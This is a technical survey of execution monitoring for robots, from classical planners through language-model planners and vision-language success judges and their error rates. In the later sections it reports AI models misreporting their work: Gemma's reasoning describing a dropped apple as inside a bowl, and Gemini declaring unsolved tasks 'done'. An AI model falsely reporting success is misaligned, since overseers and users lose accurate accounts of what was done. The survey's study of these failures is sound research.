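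Dannenhauer and Muñoz-Avila's *Raising Expectations in GDA Agents Acting in Dynamic Environments* used the structure of hierarchical plans to check a plan's whole course without comparing the complete state. Informed expectations need only the steps carried out so far, so they also suit a robot that plans a few steps at a time. Goldilocks expectations require the complete plan but no goal. They need more sensing because they include what the remaining steps need as well as what the earlier steps achieved.

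A hierarchical plan also provides conditions to check for its larger tasks. Muñoz-Avila and colleagues describe a strategy game in which a player controls a region if the player has units there and the opponent has none. Moving a unit out requires only that the unit be there, so an action-level check still passes after an enemy arrives. If the larger task requires control of the region, checking that condition reveals the problem before the player commits to further moves.

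Numeric quantities are harder to handle. For state expectations, some programs keep a range for a quantity such as fuel and shift it by the amount each action should use. If the battery is between 40% and 44% full and a trip should take 10%, the robot should arrive with 30% to 34%. The range stays the same width however far the robot goes, even though errors in estimated consumption can add up. Muñoz-Avila and colleagues knew of no work that defined informed or Goldilocks expectations for numbers.

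Reifsnyder and Muñoz-Avila's *Goal Reasoning with Goldilocks and Regression Expectations in Nondeterministic Domains* adds another extension, for actions with several possible outcomes. With such actions, the robot follows a policy, a table giving the action for each situation, instead of a fixed sequence. Suppose the igniter works half the time, and the robot uses a match when it doesn't. The match is needed in one of two equally likely branches, so it gets a weight of 0.5, while a fact needed in every branch gets a weight of 1. The robot reports a mismatch when a missing fact has a weight of at least 0.5, so it would report a missing match before trying the igniter.

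Sometimes a prediction is wrong because the model is wrong. Muñoz-Avila and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car whose brakes, because of a mechanical fault, stop it much sooner than its model predicts. The car's software detects the mismatch but can't explain it. A "metacognitive" expectation, which is about the program's own reasoning, requires every mismatch to lead to an explanation. When the program finds none, it starts to diagnose and correct its model. PLANEX had no such check and could repeat an action forever if its description was wrong. At the time, human experts had to write these expectations.

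### Which mismatches matter

The sets above specify in advance which facts to check. The other approach is to detect a change first and then work out whether it threatens the plan. *Execution Monitoring of High-Level Robot Programs* (De Giacomo, Reiter and Soutchanski, 1998) took this approach for Golog, a logic-based robot programming language. A Golog program can contain loops, conditions and choices that the robot makes later, so its monitor has to handle more than a fixed list of steps.

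Fritz describes how the monitor works after each step:

1. It receives any outside event and updates the situation from s to s′.
2. A test called Relevant(δ, s, s′) simulates δ, the rest of the program, starting from s′.
3. If the simulation reaches the end, the event is irrelevant and the robot continues.
4. If it fails, the monitor searches for the shortest repair program p such that the robot can carry out p and then δ.

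If somebody moves the kitchen robot's pot to the counter, the simulation fails at the boiling step, and the shortest repair is to put the pot back. The simulation still succeeds if somebody turns off the radio, so the robot does nothing. It would also ignore a burner left on, unless the programmer ended the program with a test that the burner was off.

The monitor is designed for a robot that observes outside events directly and does not have to infer them from sensor readings. It checks only whether an event has stopped the remaining program from working. If somebody lights the burner for the robot and the remaining program can still run, the monitor would leave in the unnecessary step of lighting it, which PLANEX would remove.

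Regression and simulation are two ways to answer the same question at different times. A program can compute the regression sets before the robot starts, which saves time later but takes memory. The Golog monitor stores no such sets, but must run a simulation whenever something changes.

A plan that can still run may have become a bad one. Fritz adapts an example in which an agent has to chop down a tree and carry it home, and her doctor has told her to rest whenever she is very tired. The planner uses estimates of her strength to produce a plan of three chops, a rest, two more chops and the walk home. However, she is exhausted after two chops. The third is still possible, so a simulation of the actions alone would succeed, but the plan would now make her faint.

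The rule about resting was in the original program but was lost when the planner turned the program into a list of actions. Fritz and his colleagues therefore stored the planner's assumptions as markers between the actions. A marker before each chop requires that the agent not be tired. If she is tired, she drops the plan and makes a new one. They used the method at several RoboCup robot football tournaments, including the 2003 and 2004 world cups. Replanning from scratch suited such a fast game, but the method could not detect in advance that later actions would fail.

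A plan can also remain valid after a better one becomes available. Fritz and McIlraith (2007), in *Monitoring Plan Optimality During Execution*, studied how to check whether a plan was still the best one. They argued that replanning after a mismatch, the usual practice, was often unnecessary. Earlier work on the PRODIGY planner had monitored the reasons for rejecting preferred options. If the kitchen robot had chosen a small burner because the large one was in use, such a monitor would check whether the large one had become free. No regression set would include that condition, because the plan works without it.

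Even a relevant fact may not be worth checking at every step. In *Approximately Optimal Monitoring of Plan Preconditions*, Craig Boutilier treated monitoring as a series of decisions under uncertainty. As Fritz explains, Boutilier objected that earlier monitors ignored the cost of checking, the errors of sensors, and the possibility that a problem would disappear before it mattered, such as a traffic jam on a road the driver would not reach for hours.

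In Boutilier's method, the program chooses at each step which preconditions to check, then whether to continue or switch to the best alternative plan. A simplified rule is to check when the probability of a problem, multiplied by the time saved by finding it now, exceeds the time the check takes. If there is a 1% chance that the pot is missing and finding out now would save ten minutes, a check is worth up to six seconds, or 0.6 seconds if the chance is 0.1%.

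The exact calculation takes too long except for very short plans, but approximations made the method practical for plans with hundreds of steps, with little loss of quality. Someone still has to supply the chance of each failure, the reliability of each sensor and the value of the best alternative. The method also starts from a given list of relevant conditions, so it can help decide when to check the pot but cannot add the burner to the list.

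### Conditions that must last

The five sets of expectations apply between steps, so none covers the case where somebody removes the pot during the eight minutes of boiling. Muñoz-Avila and colleagues acknowledge that their definitions do not cover overlapping actions either. In their example, an engine has to cool for five minutes, and the robot must start removing the engine's clamp during the fifth minute.

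Temporal logic provides a notation for such requirements. It adds operators for time to ordinary logic, including "always" (□) and "eventually" (◇), and a time limit can follow either one. This formula, with times in seconds, deals with the burner left on:

□(OnTable(egg) → ◇[0,60] ¬Lit(burner))

In words, whenever the egg is on the table, the burner must be off at some point within the next 60 seconds. The simpler formula for the pot requires "pot on burner" to be true throughout the 480 seconds of boiling.

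A monitor can test such formulas without storing everything that has happened. It uses a procedure called progression, which rewrites the formula after every observation to keep only what remains to be satisfied. When the egg reaches the table with the burner lit, the formula requires the burner to be off within 60 seconds. A second later, the limit is 59 seconds. If the burner is off before the time runs out, that requirement disappears. Otherwise, the formula becomes false and the monitor reports a failure.

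Without the time limit, "eventually" could never become false while the robot was running, because the burner might still go off later. "Always" has the opposite problem, because one bad reading makes it false. A programmer can allow for this by requiring the pot to reappear within, say, two seconds. The robot then ignores a brief sensor error but takes two seconds longer to report a pot that is really missing.

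By 2008, researchers had extensively tested a monitor of this kind on an uncrewed helicopter. Some of its conditions applied at all times and others only during particular actions. The software could extract some of them automatically from a plan, but this method would not produce the burner formula from the kitchen plan, because nothing in that plan depends on the burner being off. Whoever writes the formula also has to allow for other uses of the burner. If a person lights it for coffee while the egg is still on the table, the monitor will report a failure after a minute.

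These timings can be kept in a separate execution model instead of the planner's action descriptions. Some effects begin halfway through an action and others only after it has ended, and the delay may depend on the particular robot. Leaving these details out of the planner's descriptions gives the planner less to reason about and lets programmers reuse the descriptions on another machine. However, somebody has to keep the two models consistent.

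### Expectations from general knowledge

Temporal logic can express almost any condition, but someone has to think of each condition first. In *Monitoring the execution of robot plans using semantic knowledge* (2008), Abdelbaki Bouguerra, Lars Karlsson and Alessandro Saffiotti tried to derive extra conditions from general knowledge about the world.

Suppose a robot's action is to enter the kitchen. The only listed effect is that the robot is in the kitchen, which it usually concludes from its estimated position. If that estimate is wrong, the robot may be in the living room with a world model that places it in the kitchen. The method adds a check that does not rely on the estimate:

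1. It takes the action's explicit effect, "the robot is in the kitchen".
2. It looks up what is generally true of kitchens, for example that they contain a sink and an oven. These are implicit expectations, because no action description lists them.
3. The robot looks for these objects.
4. The monitor compares the result with the expectations to judge whether the room could be a kitchen.

Bouguerra and his colleagues built two versions and tested both in simulation and on real robots. One used LOOM, a standard knowledge representation system, and assumed reliable sensing. The other used probabilities, because a robot can fail to recognise a sink that is in front of it.

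A small calculation shows why probabilities help. Suppose the robot's position estimate gives an 80% chance of being in the kitchen and a 20% chance of being in the living room. The robot detects a sink 80% of the time when it is in the kitchen, and falsely detects one 5% of the time when it is in the living room.

- If it detects a sink, the chance that it is in the kitchen rises to 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.01), or about 98%.
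- If it does not, the chance falls to 0.16 / (0.16 + 0.19), or about 46%.

In the second case, the robot has reason to look again, but not enough evidence to report a failure. If it then detects a sofa, which it would do 70% of the time in the living room and 5% in the kitchen, the chance that it is in the kitchen falls to about 6%. Under a strict rule that kitchens have sinks, the robot would have ruled out the kitchen the first time it failed to detect a sink.

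This check's main advantage is that it uses new evidence instead of the robot's recorded location. But the evidence is only as specific as the robot's knowledge of what to expect, so in a building with two kitchens, the robot could enter the wrong one and find everything it expected.

General knowledge could also include a rule that burners are off when the kitchen is empty, which would cover an effect that is in neither the plan nor the goal. Somebody still had to enter such rules by hand, and later researchers turned to language models for this. Each rule also brings exceptions, such as a pot of stock left to simmer.

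### Learning what normal looks like

Ola Pettersson, who worked at the same Swedish university as Bouguerra's group, surveyed the field in *Execution monitoring in robotics* (2005). He observed that roboticists seldom studied monitoring for its own sake, and tended to add it when they found that they needed it. Industrial engineers had studied much the same problem under the name "fault detection and isolation". Pettersson borrowed their classification:

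| Approach | Source of the expectation | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Analytical | A mathematical model of the system | Predict the burner's temperature and compare it with the reading |
| Data-driven | Measurements from earlier runs | Learn the usual temperature curve and look for departures from it |
| Knowledge-based | Rules, causes and other expert knowledge | Conclude that a burner with gas but no flame has a faulty igniter |

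The classification depends on where an expectation comes from. The five sets for the boiled egg all draw on the planner's facts but differ in which ones they include. A data-driven monitor does not need those facts.

Pettersson's thesis, *Model-free execution monitoring in behavior-based mobile robotics*, explored this possibility for robots that combine several simple behaviours. Such a robot's exact movements are hard to predict because they depend on how the behaviours interact, so Pettersson instead used pattern recognition to classify the activity of the behaviours as normal or faulty. For instance, a robot stuck in front of a chair might keep switching between avoiding the obstacle and heading for the goal, a pattern that would be unusual on a successful trip.

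Daehyung Park, Yuuna Hoshi and Charles Kemp applied a later learning method to a robot that feeds people with disabilities. *A Multimodal Anomaly Detector for Robot-Assisted Feeding Using an LSTM-Based Variational Autoencoder* (2018) describes a neural network that learns to reconstruct 17 sensor signals from normal feeding runs. When a new run differs from these, the reconstruction is poor and the anomaly score rises. The threshold for reporting a problem changes during the run, because signals that are normal near the person's mouth may be abnormal near the bowl.

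They evaluated the detector on 1,555 feeding runs with 12 types of anomaly. Its area under the ROC curve was 0.87, higher than those of the five other detectors they tested. A randomly chosen abnormal run would therefore get a higher score than a randomly chosen normal one 87% of the time. The detector does not need a list of possible faults, but at that level of accuracy, a threshold low enough to catch most anomalies would also stop some normal meals.

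Learned expectations can include regularities that no programmer would think to write down, such as the sound of a spoon touching a bowl. They also include the habits of whoever produced the training runs. If every run ended with the burner still lit, the detector might report an anomaly the first time somebody turned the burner off.

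## Who judges success when a language model plans, 2022 to 2026

In 3T, a programmer wrote a success test for each task and chose the events that a skill could signal. Researchers who began using large language models as planners in 2022 had neither. A language model can produce the steps for cleaning up a spill without descriptions of actions, so it provides no list of effects to derive expectations from. Many skills were now neural networks trained on recordings of people operating the robot. These networks output movements, but usually no signal of whether the movements worked. Designers had to decide again which part of the software would judge the result of a step.

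### SayCan's list of steps

Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022), in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, describe SayCan, a planner for a wheeled robot with one arm that worked in an office kitchen. Each of the robot's skills had a short description, such as "pick up the sponge", and a value function, which estimated the skill's chance of success in the current situation. SayCan chose each step like this:

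1. The language model scored each skill's description by how well it fitted as the next step towards the user's request.
2. The value functions estimated each skill's chance of success.
3. SayCan multiplied the two numbers and ran the skill with the highest product.
4. It added that skill's description to the text of the plan and started again, until the best choice was "done".

Suppose the language model gives "pick up the sponge" a score of 0.6 and "find a sponge" a score of 0.3. If there is no sponge in view, the value functions might estimate the chances of success at 0.1 and 0.9. Multiplying each score by its chance of success gives 0.06 and 0.27, so the robot looks for a sponge first.

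A value function works like a test of the next skill's preconditions and does not check the last skill's effects. SayCan added a skill's description to the plan whether or not the skill had worked, the same fault that Gat criticised in the step counter. If the robot failed to grasp the sponge, a low value might stop it from trying to deliver one, but the plan would still list the sponge as picked up, so the language model had little reason to propose picking it up again. Ahn and colleagues acknowledged that SayCan could not easily react when a skill failed despite a high value.

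"Do As I Can, Not As I Say" (2022) reports tests of SayCan, a robot system with a language-model planner, on 101 requests in a mock kitchen. Human raters judged 84% of the plans correct, and the robot completed 74% of the requests. In a real office kitchen, the figures were 81% and 60%. For 21 requests that involved drawers, every plan was correct, but the robot completed only 33% of the requests because its skills failed along the way.

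### Reporting results to the planner

Later in 2022, *Inner Monologue* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2022) added the missing reports. After each skill ended, the software inserted a line of text into the language model's input, for example to report that the last action had failed. The software could also list the objects in view. The language model then used this information to choose the next step, and could repeat the failed step or try another.

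In the kitchen, two neural networks judged each skill by comparing the camera images from before and after it. One estimated the probability that the robot had done what the skill's description specified. The other picked, from all the robot's skills, the one that best explained the change between the images. The software reported success only if the probability was above a threshold and the second network picked the intended skill. The team added the second network so that fewer failures would be reported as successes.

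The trials compared SayCan with two versions of Inner Monologue. In some trials, a person interfered with a running skill to make it fail.

| Tasks completed | SayCan | With success reports | With success reports and object lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No disturbances** | | | |
| Picking up objects | 50% | 62.5% | 75% |
| Driving and handling objects | 50% | 50% | 75% |
| Using drawers | 83.3% | 83.3% | 100% |
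| **With disturbances** | | | |
| Picking up objects | 12.5% | 25% | 33.3% |
| Driving and handling objects | 0% | 25% | 75% |
| Using drawers | 0% | 44.4% | 44.4% |
| **All trials** | 30.8% | 48.7% | 60.4% |

About 120 trials covered all 18 combinations, so each percentage is based on roughly seven runs, but the pattern is still clear. Success reports made little difference when nobody interfered, but SayCan almost never recovered from a forced failure without them. The object lists helped even more in tasks that combined driving and handling, probably because a planner needs to know what is available before it can choose a different step. A person supplied these lists, so the best results did not come from a fully automatic robot.

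In a simulation with blocks and bowls, Huang and colleagues compared a report on whether the last action had succeeded with a list of all the subgoals that were currently true. The robot put blocks in matching bowls successfully in 70% of runs with the report and 82% with the list. For stacking all the blocks, the figures were 10% and 26%. Only the list could show that an earlier success had been undone, such as when a tower fell over. Both the report and the list used exact positions from the simulator.

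If the detector missed a success, the robot made an unnecessary extra attempt, and if it missed a failure, the planner continued with a false record of the world. Even when the detector's report was correct, the language model sometimes ignored it and proposed using objects that were not there.

### When control returns to the planner

Newer robots often have two levels. The upper level is a vision-language model, a language model that can also process images. It chooses the steps and sends each one as a written instruction to a vision-language-action model (VLA), a learned policy that turns images and an instruction directly into motion. One VLA can replace a library of skills. These designs often have no separate sequencer to decide when a step has ended, so the designers must assign that job to one of the two models or to a timer.

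Hu, Shridhar and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters in Orchestrating Robot Policies*, compared three rules for returning control to the planner, using a simulated robot with two arms:

- **A timer** returns control after a fixed interval. Helix, another two-level system, uses this rule.
- **A success detector** returns control when it judges that the robot has carried out the instruction.
- **A predicted duration** comes from the planner, which estimates how long each instruction will take.

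The success detector performed consistently well. Predicted durations did worst, probably because a learned policy takes a different amount of time on each attempt. The choice of method mattered little for short tasks, which need few changes of instruction.

When a timer returns control to the planner, the planner still has to judge progress. It checks new images each time and can repeat the same instruction if the step is unfinished. PLANEX reassessed its place in the plan in much the same way. Hu and colleagues found that intervals of four to eight seconds kept most of the benefit of frequent checks without calling the large model too often.

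The success detector received the exact state of the simulated world, an advantage a real robot would not have. In tests with a less accurate detector, the robot coped with moderate errors, but its performance fell sharply when errors became frequent. The planner also did best when it received information from the simulator about which objects were touching.

In Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics series, the upper model judges whether a task has succeeded. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) measures success detection as a separate ability. One example is moving a pack of biscuits from a basket to a shelf, next to a blue bowl, where no single camera shows enough to confirm the result. *Gemini Robotics ER 2* lists "success tracking" as a capability of the current upper model, which can direct any vision-language-action model (VLA). The VLA therefore doesn't have to report whether it has succeeded.

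Gemini Robotics ER 2 calls a VLA or a navigation program as a tool and watches continuous video while it runs. In Google's tests, the model sorted video frames into five levels of progress with 57.4% accuracy, where random guessing would give about 20%. It was better at finding when an event happened, such as the moment to stop pouring coffee, with 91.3% accuracy and an average error of 0.96 seconds. A delay that long could make the coffee overflow, though it would hardly matter when placing a cup on a shelf.

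Other groups have adopted similar designs. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026) lists more than a dozen families of models for the upper level, including Embodied-R1.5, which has a built-in loop for correcting errors. The check can be as simple as a yes-or-no question. In *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026), the model receives a video of a robot that is supposed to load a coffee machine and must say whether the robot has finished grasping the capsules.

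A planner that keeps looking at the results can greatly improve a weak policy. In *Addressing the Orchestration Gap in Generalist Robots via Physical Agency* (2026), the VLA π0.5 completed 12.8% of a set of simulated tasks by itself. When a vision-language model directed it in a loop, it completed 44.3% to 53.3%, depending on which of nine models was used. Some of that gain came from breaking tasks into easier steps, so the result does not show how well the models judged success.

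### How often the judges are wrong

In *Guardian*, Pacaud, Garcia and colleagues (2025) trained a vision-language model specifically to detect robot failures. It recognised 91% of successful attempts and 76% of failed ones. It caught 96% of the failures in which the robot had made no progress, which are easy to see.

At these error rates, how far an approval can be trusted depends on how often the skill works. If a skill works 90% of the time, about 3% of the steps the judge approves will be failures. But *MolmoSpaces-CommonSense* (Guru, Argus and colleagues, 2026) found that the best of five learned policies picked up an object surrounded by clutter in only 18% of simulated attempts. If Guardian's error rates applied there, about 55% of the approved attempts would be failures.

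Guru and colleagues also asked four vision-language models, including Gemini 3.1 and Gemini Robotics ER 1.6, to sort videos of such attempts into successes and four kinds of failure. The researchers considered judging easier than doing the task, because a judge only has to recognise the outcome, but the models still struggled to judge reliably.

*FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) is the broadest comparison. It tested 13 models on 2,197 attempts from 14 sources, most of them real robots. It used balanced accuracy, the average of the share of successes and the share of failures that a model recognises, so guessing scores 0.5. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, scored 0.77, and Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0 scored 0.61. The comparison did not include Gemini Robotics ER 2 or the leading general models of late 2026, which may do better.

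Accuracy depended heavily on what the cameras could show. The models usually detected when a robot had moved the wrong object, but often missed a gripper closing on nothing or a part stopping just short of its slot. On assembly tasks that depended on such contact, no model scored above 0.60. Four of the sources had also recorded forces or sound, but the test used only images and the written instruction. More than 30 years earlier, Smith and Gini's assembly arm had used force sensors in its gripper to detect such failures.

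Navasardyan and colleagues examined the written reasoning of Gemma-4-31B-it, one of the two best models, and found that it tended to judge actions successful when the evidence was unclear. In one video, the robot drops an apple on the way to a bowl, and the bowl is empty in every later frame, but the model's reasoning described the apple as clearly visible inside the bowl. SIPE similarly counted an action as successful unless somebody reported a problem. More reasoning did not seem to help, since the model's explanations were longer on average when its answer was wrong. Cropping the images to the relevant area raised Gemini's score by about 2.3 points, correcting 223 judgements but making 160 correct ones wrong.

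Training models specifically to detect robot failures has not solved the problem either. The five models trained this way all scored below the general models they started from, some only slightly. Guardian did better than its original model on the two sources from its own project, but worse on the other eleven. RoboFAC-7B, another of the five, had a published accuracy of 80.6%, but about 80% of the attempts in its original test were failures. On a balanced sample, it classified 58 of 60 attempts as failures, including 28 of the 30 successes.

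In *RoboJev*, Chen (2026) found a similar limit. His open model reached a balanced accuracy of 95.2% on new attempts by a robot model also in its training data. On attempts from unfamiliar laboratories and robots, the area under its ROC curve was 0.890, slightly below the 0.900 of the model he started from. A judge therefore needs to be tested on the robot and tasks it will monitor.

### Detectors that read the policy

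The other option is to look for signs of failure in the policy itself. Gu, Ju and colleagues (2025) observed in *SAFE* that a VLA's internal activity during failed attempts was similar across different tasks. In their detector, also called SAFE, a small neural network converts the numbers from the VLA's last internal layer into a failure score each time the VLA predicts new actions. To train it, they only had to label whole attempts as successes or failures, without marking when each failure began.

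SAFE raises an alarm when the score crosses a threshold that changes during the attempt. A statistical method called conformal prediction sets the threshold using the scores of earlier successful attempts. If a user accepts false alarms in, for example, 10% of successful attempts, the method sets the threshold to match. This works only if new attempts resemble the earlier ones, and it does not guarantee that the detector will catch any particular share of failures.

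Gu and colleagues tested SAFE with three VLAs in simulation and with one of them in 13 tasks on a real Franka arm. In simulation, the average area under the ROC curve was about 0.82 for tasks in the training data and 0.78 for new ones; guessing would give 0.5. SAFE's calculation added less than a millisecond to each prediction. In the examples from the real arm, the alarm came after the policy had frozen or an object had slipped from the gripper. In some simulated failures it came earlier, possibly before a person would have noticed a problem.

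*Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) describes an older method, a monitor called Sentinel that checks whether a policy's successive predictions agree. Many learned policies predict a sequence of actions, carry out the first part and then predict again, so consecutive predictions overlap. For example, a policy might predict 16 actions and carry out eight, and its next prediction would cover the remaining eight again. If the two versions differ greatly, the policy may be behaving erratically. Some policies can choose at random between several good movements, so Sentinel compares large samples of predictions instead of single ones.

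A policy can also move a robot smoothly and consistently towards the wrong place. Sentinel therefore runs a vision-language model alongside the consistency check to check whether the robot is making progress. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes this as divide and conquer, with a specialised detector for each kind of failure.

The consistency check's accuracy depends on the policy it monitors. When Gu and colleagues tested the check without the vision-language model, it was the best method on new tasks for the VLA π0-FAST, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.85. For the related model π0, it scored 0.48, no better than guessing. They sampled ten predictions, compared with 256 in the original work, and this still made the VLAs take 1.5 to 2.2 times as long to respond.

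*VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) combines both kinds of evidence. Its detector measures how far the VLA's internal activity is from its activity on the training data, and compares overlapping predictions. It needs no examples of failure and no second large model.

| | Judge above the skill | Detector inside the skill |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Images and the instruction | The policy's internal activity or predicted actions |
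| Time of the check | After the attempt, at intervals, or on continuous video | Each time the policy predicts actions |
| Use with a different policy | Possible without changes | Needs new training or calibration |
| Known weakness | Failures that depend on contact | Unfamiliar surroundings and instructions |

According to Navasardyan and colleagues, detectors that read a policy's internal activity become less accurate when the clutter, lighting, objects or wording of the instruction change. The policy is also more likely to fail under these conditions.

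### Does a learned skill detect its own failure?

Gat required every skill to detect its own failures, and Firby wanted groups of skills that always signal success or failure. An ordinary VLA does neither. In two of SAFE's simulated tests, the policy missed its grasp but went on to make the placing movement with an empty gripper. FailBench draws 67 of its failures from a real arm's attempts to move items between bins. Of these, 61 ended only because time ran out, which Firby had called the crudest way to end a skill.

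SayCan's learned skills could at least end their own execution, but stopping did not indicate success. Shakey's routines had also returned control in the same way whether they had succeeded or failed, so the caller had to test the result. Unlike a vision-language-action (VLA) model, however, Shakey's routines recorded their findings in the world model.

The policy's internal activity contains evidence of failure, as SAFE shows. *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?* (2026) separates this activity into features and finds those strongly associated with success or failure. A vision-language model then describes what the robot was doing when each feature became active. But the policy does not automatically use this evidence to signal failure or change its plan. A skill that combines the policy with an added detector can signal some of its own failures, though far from all of them.

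The missed failures still matter even if the robot can try again. Suppose a skill fails on 30% of attempts and the planner allows three attempts, as in the earlier table of retries. With Guardian's error rates, about 10% of tasks would end in a failure that the judge had marked as a success. Without a judge, 30% of tasks would end in failure.

Simulators can hide this problem by providing skills that report their errors. OmniGibson's *symbolic_semantic_action_primitives* is a set of such skills for testing planners. To pick up a cup, the software places it in the gripper without simulating the arm's movement. It then checks whether the gripper holds the right object. If not, it reports the failed condition, sometimes with a hint such as "maybe try again". By default, it makes up to three attempts.

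These skills meet Firby's requirement for a clear signal almost perfectly, because the check reads the simulator's record. They are useful for testing whether a planner responds sensibly to an error message. But a planner that does well with them may do much worse with a real VLA, which might miss the cup and continue without reporting an error.

### Judges that share a model with the planner

A model that both plans and judges could make the same mistake twice. Suppose the kitchen robot's planner mistakes a saucepan lid for a plate and tells the VLA to put the egg on it. The same model may then confirm that the egg is on a plate. The shared model in IDEA carried a similar risk.

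In *Robo-Harness K1* (2026), Gemini controlled a simulated arm using ordinary camera images and decided for itself when each task was finished. It failed 50 of 60 tasks. In 17 of those failures it submitted "done" on an unsolved task, and in another 25 it reached the step limit. This shows that a model can wrongly approve its own actions, but not that a different model would have caught the errors.

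FailBench offers indirect evidence on whether a different model would help. For each pair of models, Navasardyan and colleagues divided the number of attempts that both misjudged by the number that at least one misjudged. The ratio averaged 0.28, so most errors were not shared. For the two best models, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemma-4-31B-it, it was 0.27, compared with about 0.14 if their errors had been independent. Those two models come from the same company, but the ratio for Gemini and OpenAI's GPT-4o was almost as high, at 0.26.

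A majority vote among the three best models scored 0.78 in that test, compared with 0.76 for the best model alone. If the models' errors had been independent, the vote would have scored about 0.83. On contact-heavy assembly, the vote scored only 0.55. Eleven models all misjudged the same 59 attempts, not counting two models that almost always answered "failure". A second model can therefore catch some errors, but it has the same difficulty when the images do not show what happened.

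Guru and colleagues found that learned policies with quite different designs also tended to fail in the same ways, and suggested that the cause was the robot data used to train all of them.

Better observations may help more than a second opinion based on the same images. *Robo-Harness K1* also tested an interface that gave models more information about the scene and allowed more rounds of checking and correction. With this interface, the model Astra completed 93.3% of the 60 tasks, up from 63.3% with ordinary images, while the average time per attempt rose from 4.5 to 7.3 minutes. Astra was in charge both times, but the interface also helped it choose its movements, so the improvement cannot be due entirely to better judgement of success.

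## Watching conditions during and after the steps of a language-model plan, 2023 to 2026

A language model's plan for the boiled egg may be only six phrases, such as "fill the pot" and "light the burner". None of them specifies that boiling needs the flame, so Shakey's executor could not have computed kernels from them. A model that judges success can still check the result of each step, but nothing in the plan would trigger a check on the pot while the robot is at the fridge.

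From 2023, researchers had language models write conditions as well as plan steps. Some had the model name the conditions to watch during each step. Others had it write full descriptions of the actions, from which a program could work out the conditions.

### DoReMi's yes-or-no questions

Guo, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *DoReMi*, had the model name the conditions directly. Their system works like this:

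1. The language model chooses the next skill, then continues its text after the word "Constraint:" with conditions that should hold.
2. The robot starts the skill.
3. Every 0.2 seconds, a vision-language model looks at the camera image and answers "yes" or "no" for each constraint.
4. If any answer is "no", the robot abandons the skill, and the language model plans again with the violated constraint in its prompt.

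For example, when the robot carries a box to a table, the constraint is that it is holding the box. Inner Monologue would detect a dropped box only at the end of the walk, whereas with DoReMi the robot can stop and go back for it.

The language model also carried constraints forward. In one task, the robot had to put a red block on a brown one and a green block on top. While it was picking up the green block, the constraints still included "the red block is on the brown block", an effect of an earlier step. A kernel would have contained the same fact, but it would have been computed from action descriptions, which this system did not have.

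Such a list isn't guaranteed to be right, though. In the printed example, the tower collapses, and the model then has the robot pick up the green block and place the red one. While the robot picks up the green block, the red block must be on the brown one, but the detector has just reported that it isn't. Taken literally, this constraint would stop the robot as soon as it moved. The example also lists "the robot is holding red block" as a constraint on picking up the red block, although this can't be true until the robot has picked it up.

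Guo and colleagues compared DoReMi with SayCan, which had no checks, and with a version of Inner Monologue that received perfect information after every step. These are the success rates in simulation at the highest level of disturbance:

| Task | SayCan | Perfect check after each step | DoReMi | DoReMi with a retrained detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid obstacles | 40% | 40% | 90% | 90% |
| Carry a box | 42% | 96% | 94% | 96% |
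| Collect food | 18% | 96% | 37% | 91% |
| Stack blocks | 21% | 64% | 55% | Not tested |

The obstacle task is the clearest case for watching conditions during a step. Even perfect information at the end of the step did not help, because the robot had already met the obstacle. In the box task, the check at the end was accurate enough, but runs took 61 seconds on average, compared with 37 using DoReMi's retrained detector.

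Performance on the food task depended heavily on the detector, which answered 103 of 138 test questions correctly at first and 131 after training on 128 labelled images. A real humanoid robot completed 90% of food-collecting trials and 80% of stacking trials with the retrained detector, compared with 20% of each with the original.

### From constraints to geometry

*Code-as-Monitor* (Zhou, Su and colleagues, 2024) separated two kinds of condition that DoReMi had mixed. It used GPT-4o to write one list of constraints that must hold throughout a step and another of constraints that must hold when the step ends. For example, while a robot carries a pan of bread to the stove, the bread must stay in the pan and the pan must stay level. At the end, the pan must be above the stove.

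The system then converts each constraint into arithmetic:

1. A segmentation model, which outlines objects in an image, finds the parts that matter, such as the surface of the pan.
2. Depth cameras give their positions in space, and the software reduces each part to a few points, a line or a surface.
3. GPT-4o receives the images with these shapes marked on them and writes a short program. The program might calculate the pan's angle and report a failure if it tilts by more than 15 degrees.
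4. A tracking program follows the points while the robot moves, and the code runs on their latest positions without calling GPT-4o again.
5. If a test fails, the robot stops and the program returns a written reason, which the planner uses to choose its next step.

The 15-degree limit lets the robot act before the bread falls out. It serves the same purpose as the tilt limits for JPL's rover, except that a language model chose the quantity to measure and wrote the test.

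In a simulated stacking task with large errors in placing the blocks, the robot succeeded in 63% of runs with Code-as-Monitor and 40% with either DoReMi or Inner Monologue. In another task, the robot had to sweep half of a pile of blocks into an area and then stop. It succeeded in 75% of runs with Code-as-Monitor, which counted points inside the area, but in only 17% with DoReMi and 18% with Inner Monologue, which both asked a model to judge the amount from an image.

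When pouring tea, the robot succeeded in 10% to 20% of runs with its motion controller alone, depending on the disturbance. Adding DoReMi reduced this to zero, because its vision-language model misjudged the teapot's tilt from single images. Adding Code-as-Monitor instead raised it to between 30% and 50%. Each figure comes from only ten runs, but a monitor that gives false alarms can make a robot less successful than it would be with no monitor.

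Zhou and colleagues measured completed tasks but did not report what share of failures the code detected. That figure is also missing for Alfred and Chip. The method also suits some conditions better than others. A flame has no fixed edges to track, so a monitor for the kitchen robot's burner would probably have to measure the angle of the knob. It would then miss a failed igniter, because the knob would still be in the right position.

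### Can a model write the causal links?

The constraints in both systems apply to one step at a time. They may include conditions that later steps need, as in the stacking example, but only if the model generates them. A program could identify these conditions reliably if it had each action's preconditions and effects. This would depend on whether a language model can write those accurately enough.

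Researchers usually test how well language models write action descriptions by using PDDL (Planning Domain Definition Language), the standard notation for descriptions like those of STRIPS. In an early test, reported in *Leveraging Pre-trained Large Language Models to Construct and Utilize World Models* (2023), GPT-4's descriptions contained about 45 errors, which experts corrected. In rare cases, an action's effects contradicted each other. *Text2World* (2025) extended the tests to hundreds of domains, each a set of related actions, and found that even the best model had limited ability.

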